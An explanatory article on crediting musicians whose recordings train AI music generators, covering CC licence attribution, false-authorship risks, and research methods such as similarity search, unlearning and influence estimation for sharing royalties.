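A developer can credit a model's training data by linking to the same file. The licence probably doesn't require this if the model contains none of the songs, but it takes very little effort and lets musicians see where their work was used. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) recognises that a list of millions of sources may help other developers more than ordinary users, and that someone who collects pages from the web may not know who made the work on them.

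Giving credit is harder for a generated song. If the song copies a recognisable melody from a track under a BY licence, whoever posts it needs to credit that musician, and a link to a list of 55,000 names would hardly be enough. The user may not know that the melody was copied. Software that compares each output with the training set could warn them.

If the output copies nothing protected, the licence requires no credit, and naming a musician could mislead people. CC licences forbid any suggestion that the musician endorses the use. British law also lets people object to being falsely named as a work's author. A credit such as "Trained on music by 3,500 artists, listed here" would be accurate, but "by Ana Soler" would wrongly name her as the author.

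### Can software tell which songs influenced an output?

Paying musicians for their part in a generated song requires estimating how much each training song influenced it, because a song can shape a model without any of its melody appearing in the output. The obvious test is to remove one track, retrain the model and see what changes. If each retraining took a day, testing 55,000 tracks would take about 150 years on one system, so researchers use faster methods.

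One shortcut is to look for similar music. In 2024 Julia Barnett, Hugo Flores Garcia and Bryan Pardo took the five million clips used to train VampNet, an open music generator, and searched for the ones most similar to a given piece of audio. They compared two kinds of embeddings and checked the results with human listeners. This method can find a likely source of copying, but similarity doesn't prove influence, because the same search would find close matches for a song that a person wrote in 1990.

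As another shortcut, Woosung Choi and colleagues at Sony made a text-to-music model "unlearn" a piece of audio in 2025, then measured which training tracks it handled worse. The tracks with the largest decline had presumably contributed most to that audio. The team tested many settings for consistency and compared the results with a similarity search. Consistent results can still be wrong, and nobody knows each track's true influence in a model of that size.

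Influence estimates can be checked better on small models, which can be retrained on different parts of their data. Junwei Deng, Shiyuan Zhang and Jiaqi Ma proposed sharing royalties based on such estimates, and tested the method on a small generator of piano music. Their results support the idea that the estimates contain information about influence, but don't show that the method would work for a commercial generator trained on millions of full recordings with singing.

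These methods are good enough to suggest which tracks a user might want to hear or check for copying, but not yet accurate enough to decide what one musician earns from one song. Random errors might largely cancel out over millions of songs, making yearly payments more reliable, but consistent bias would not. For example, if a method favoured songs that appear several times in the training set, their owners would be overpaid every year. STIM was therefore sensible to include in its licence a fallback for unreliable estimates.
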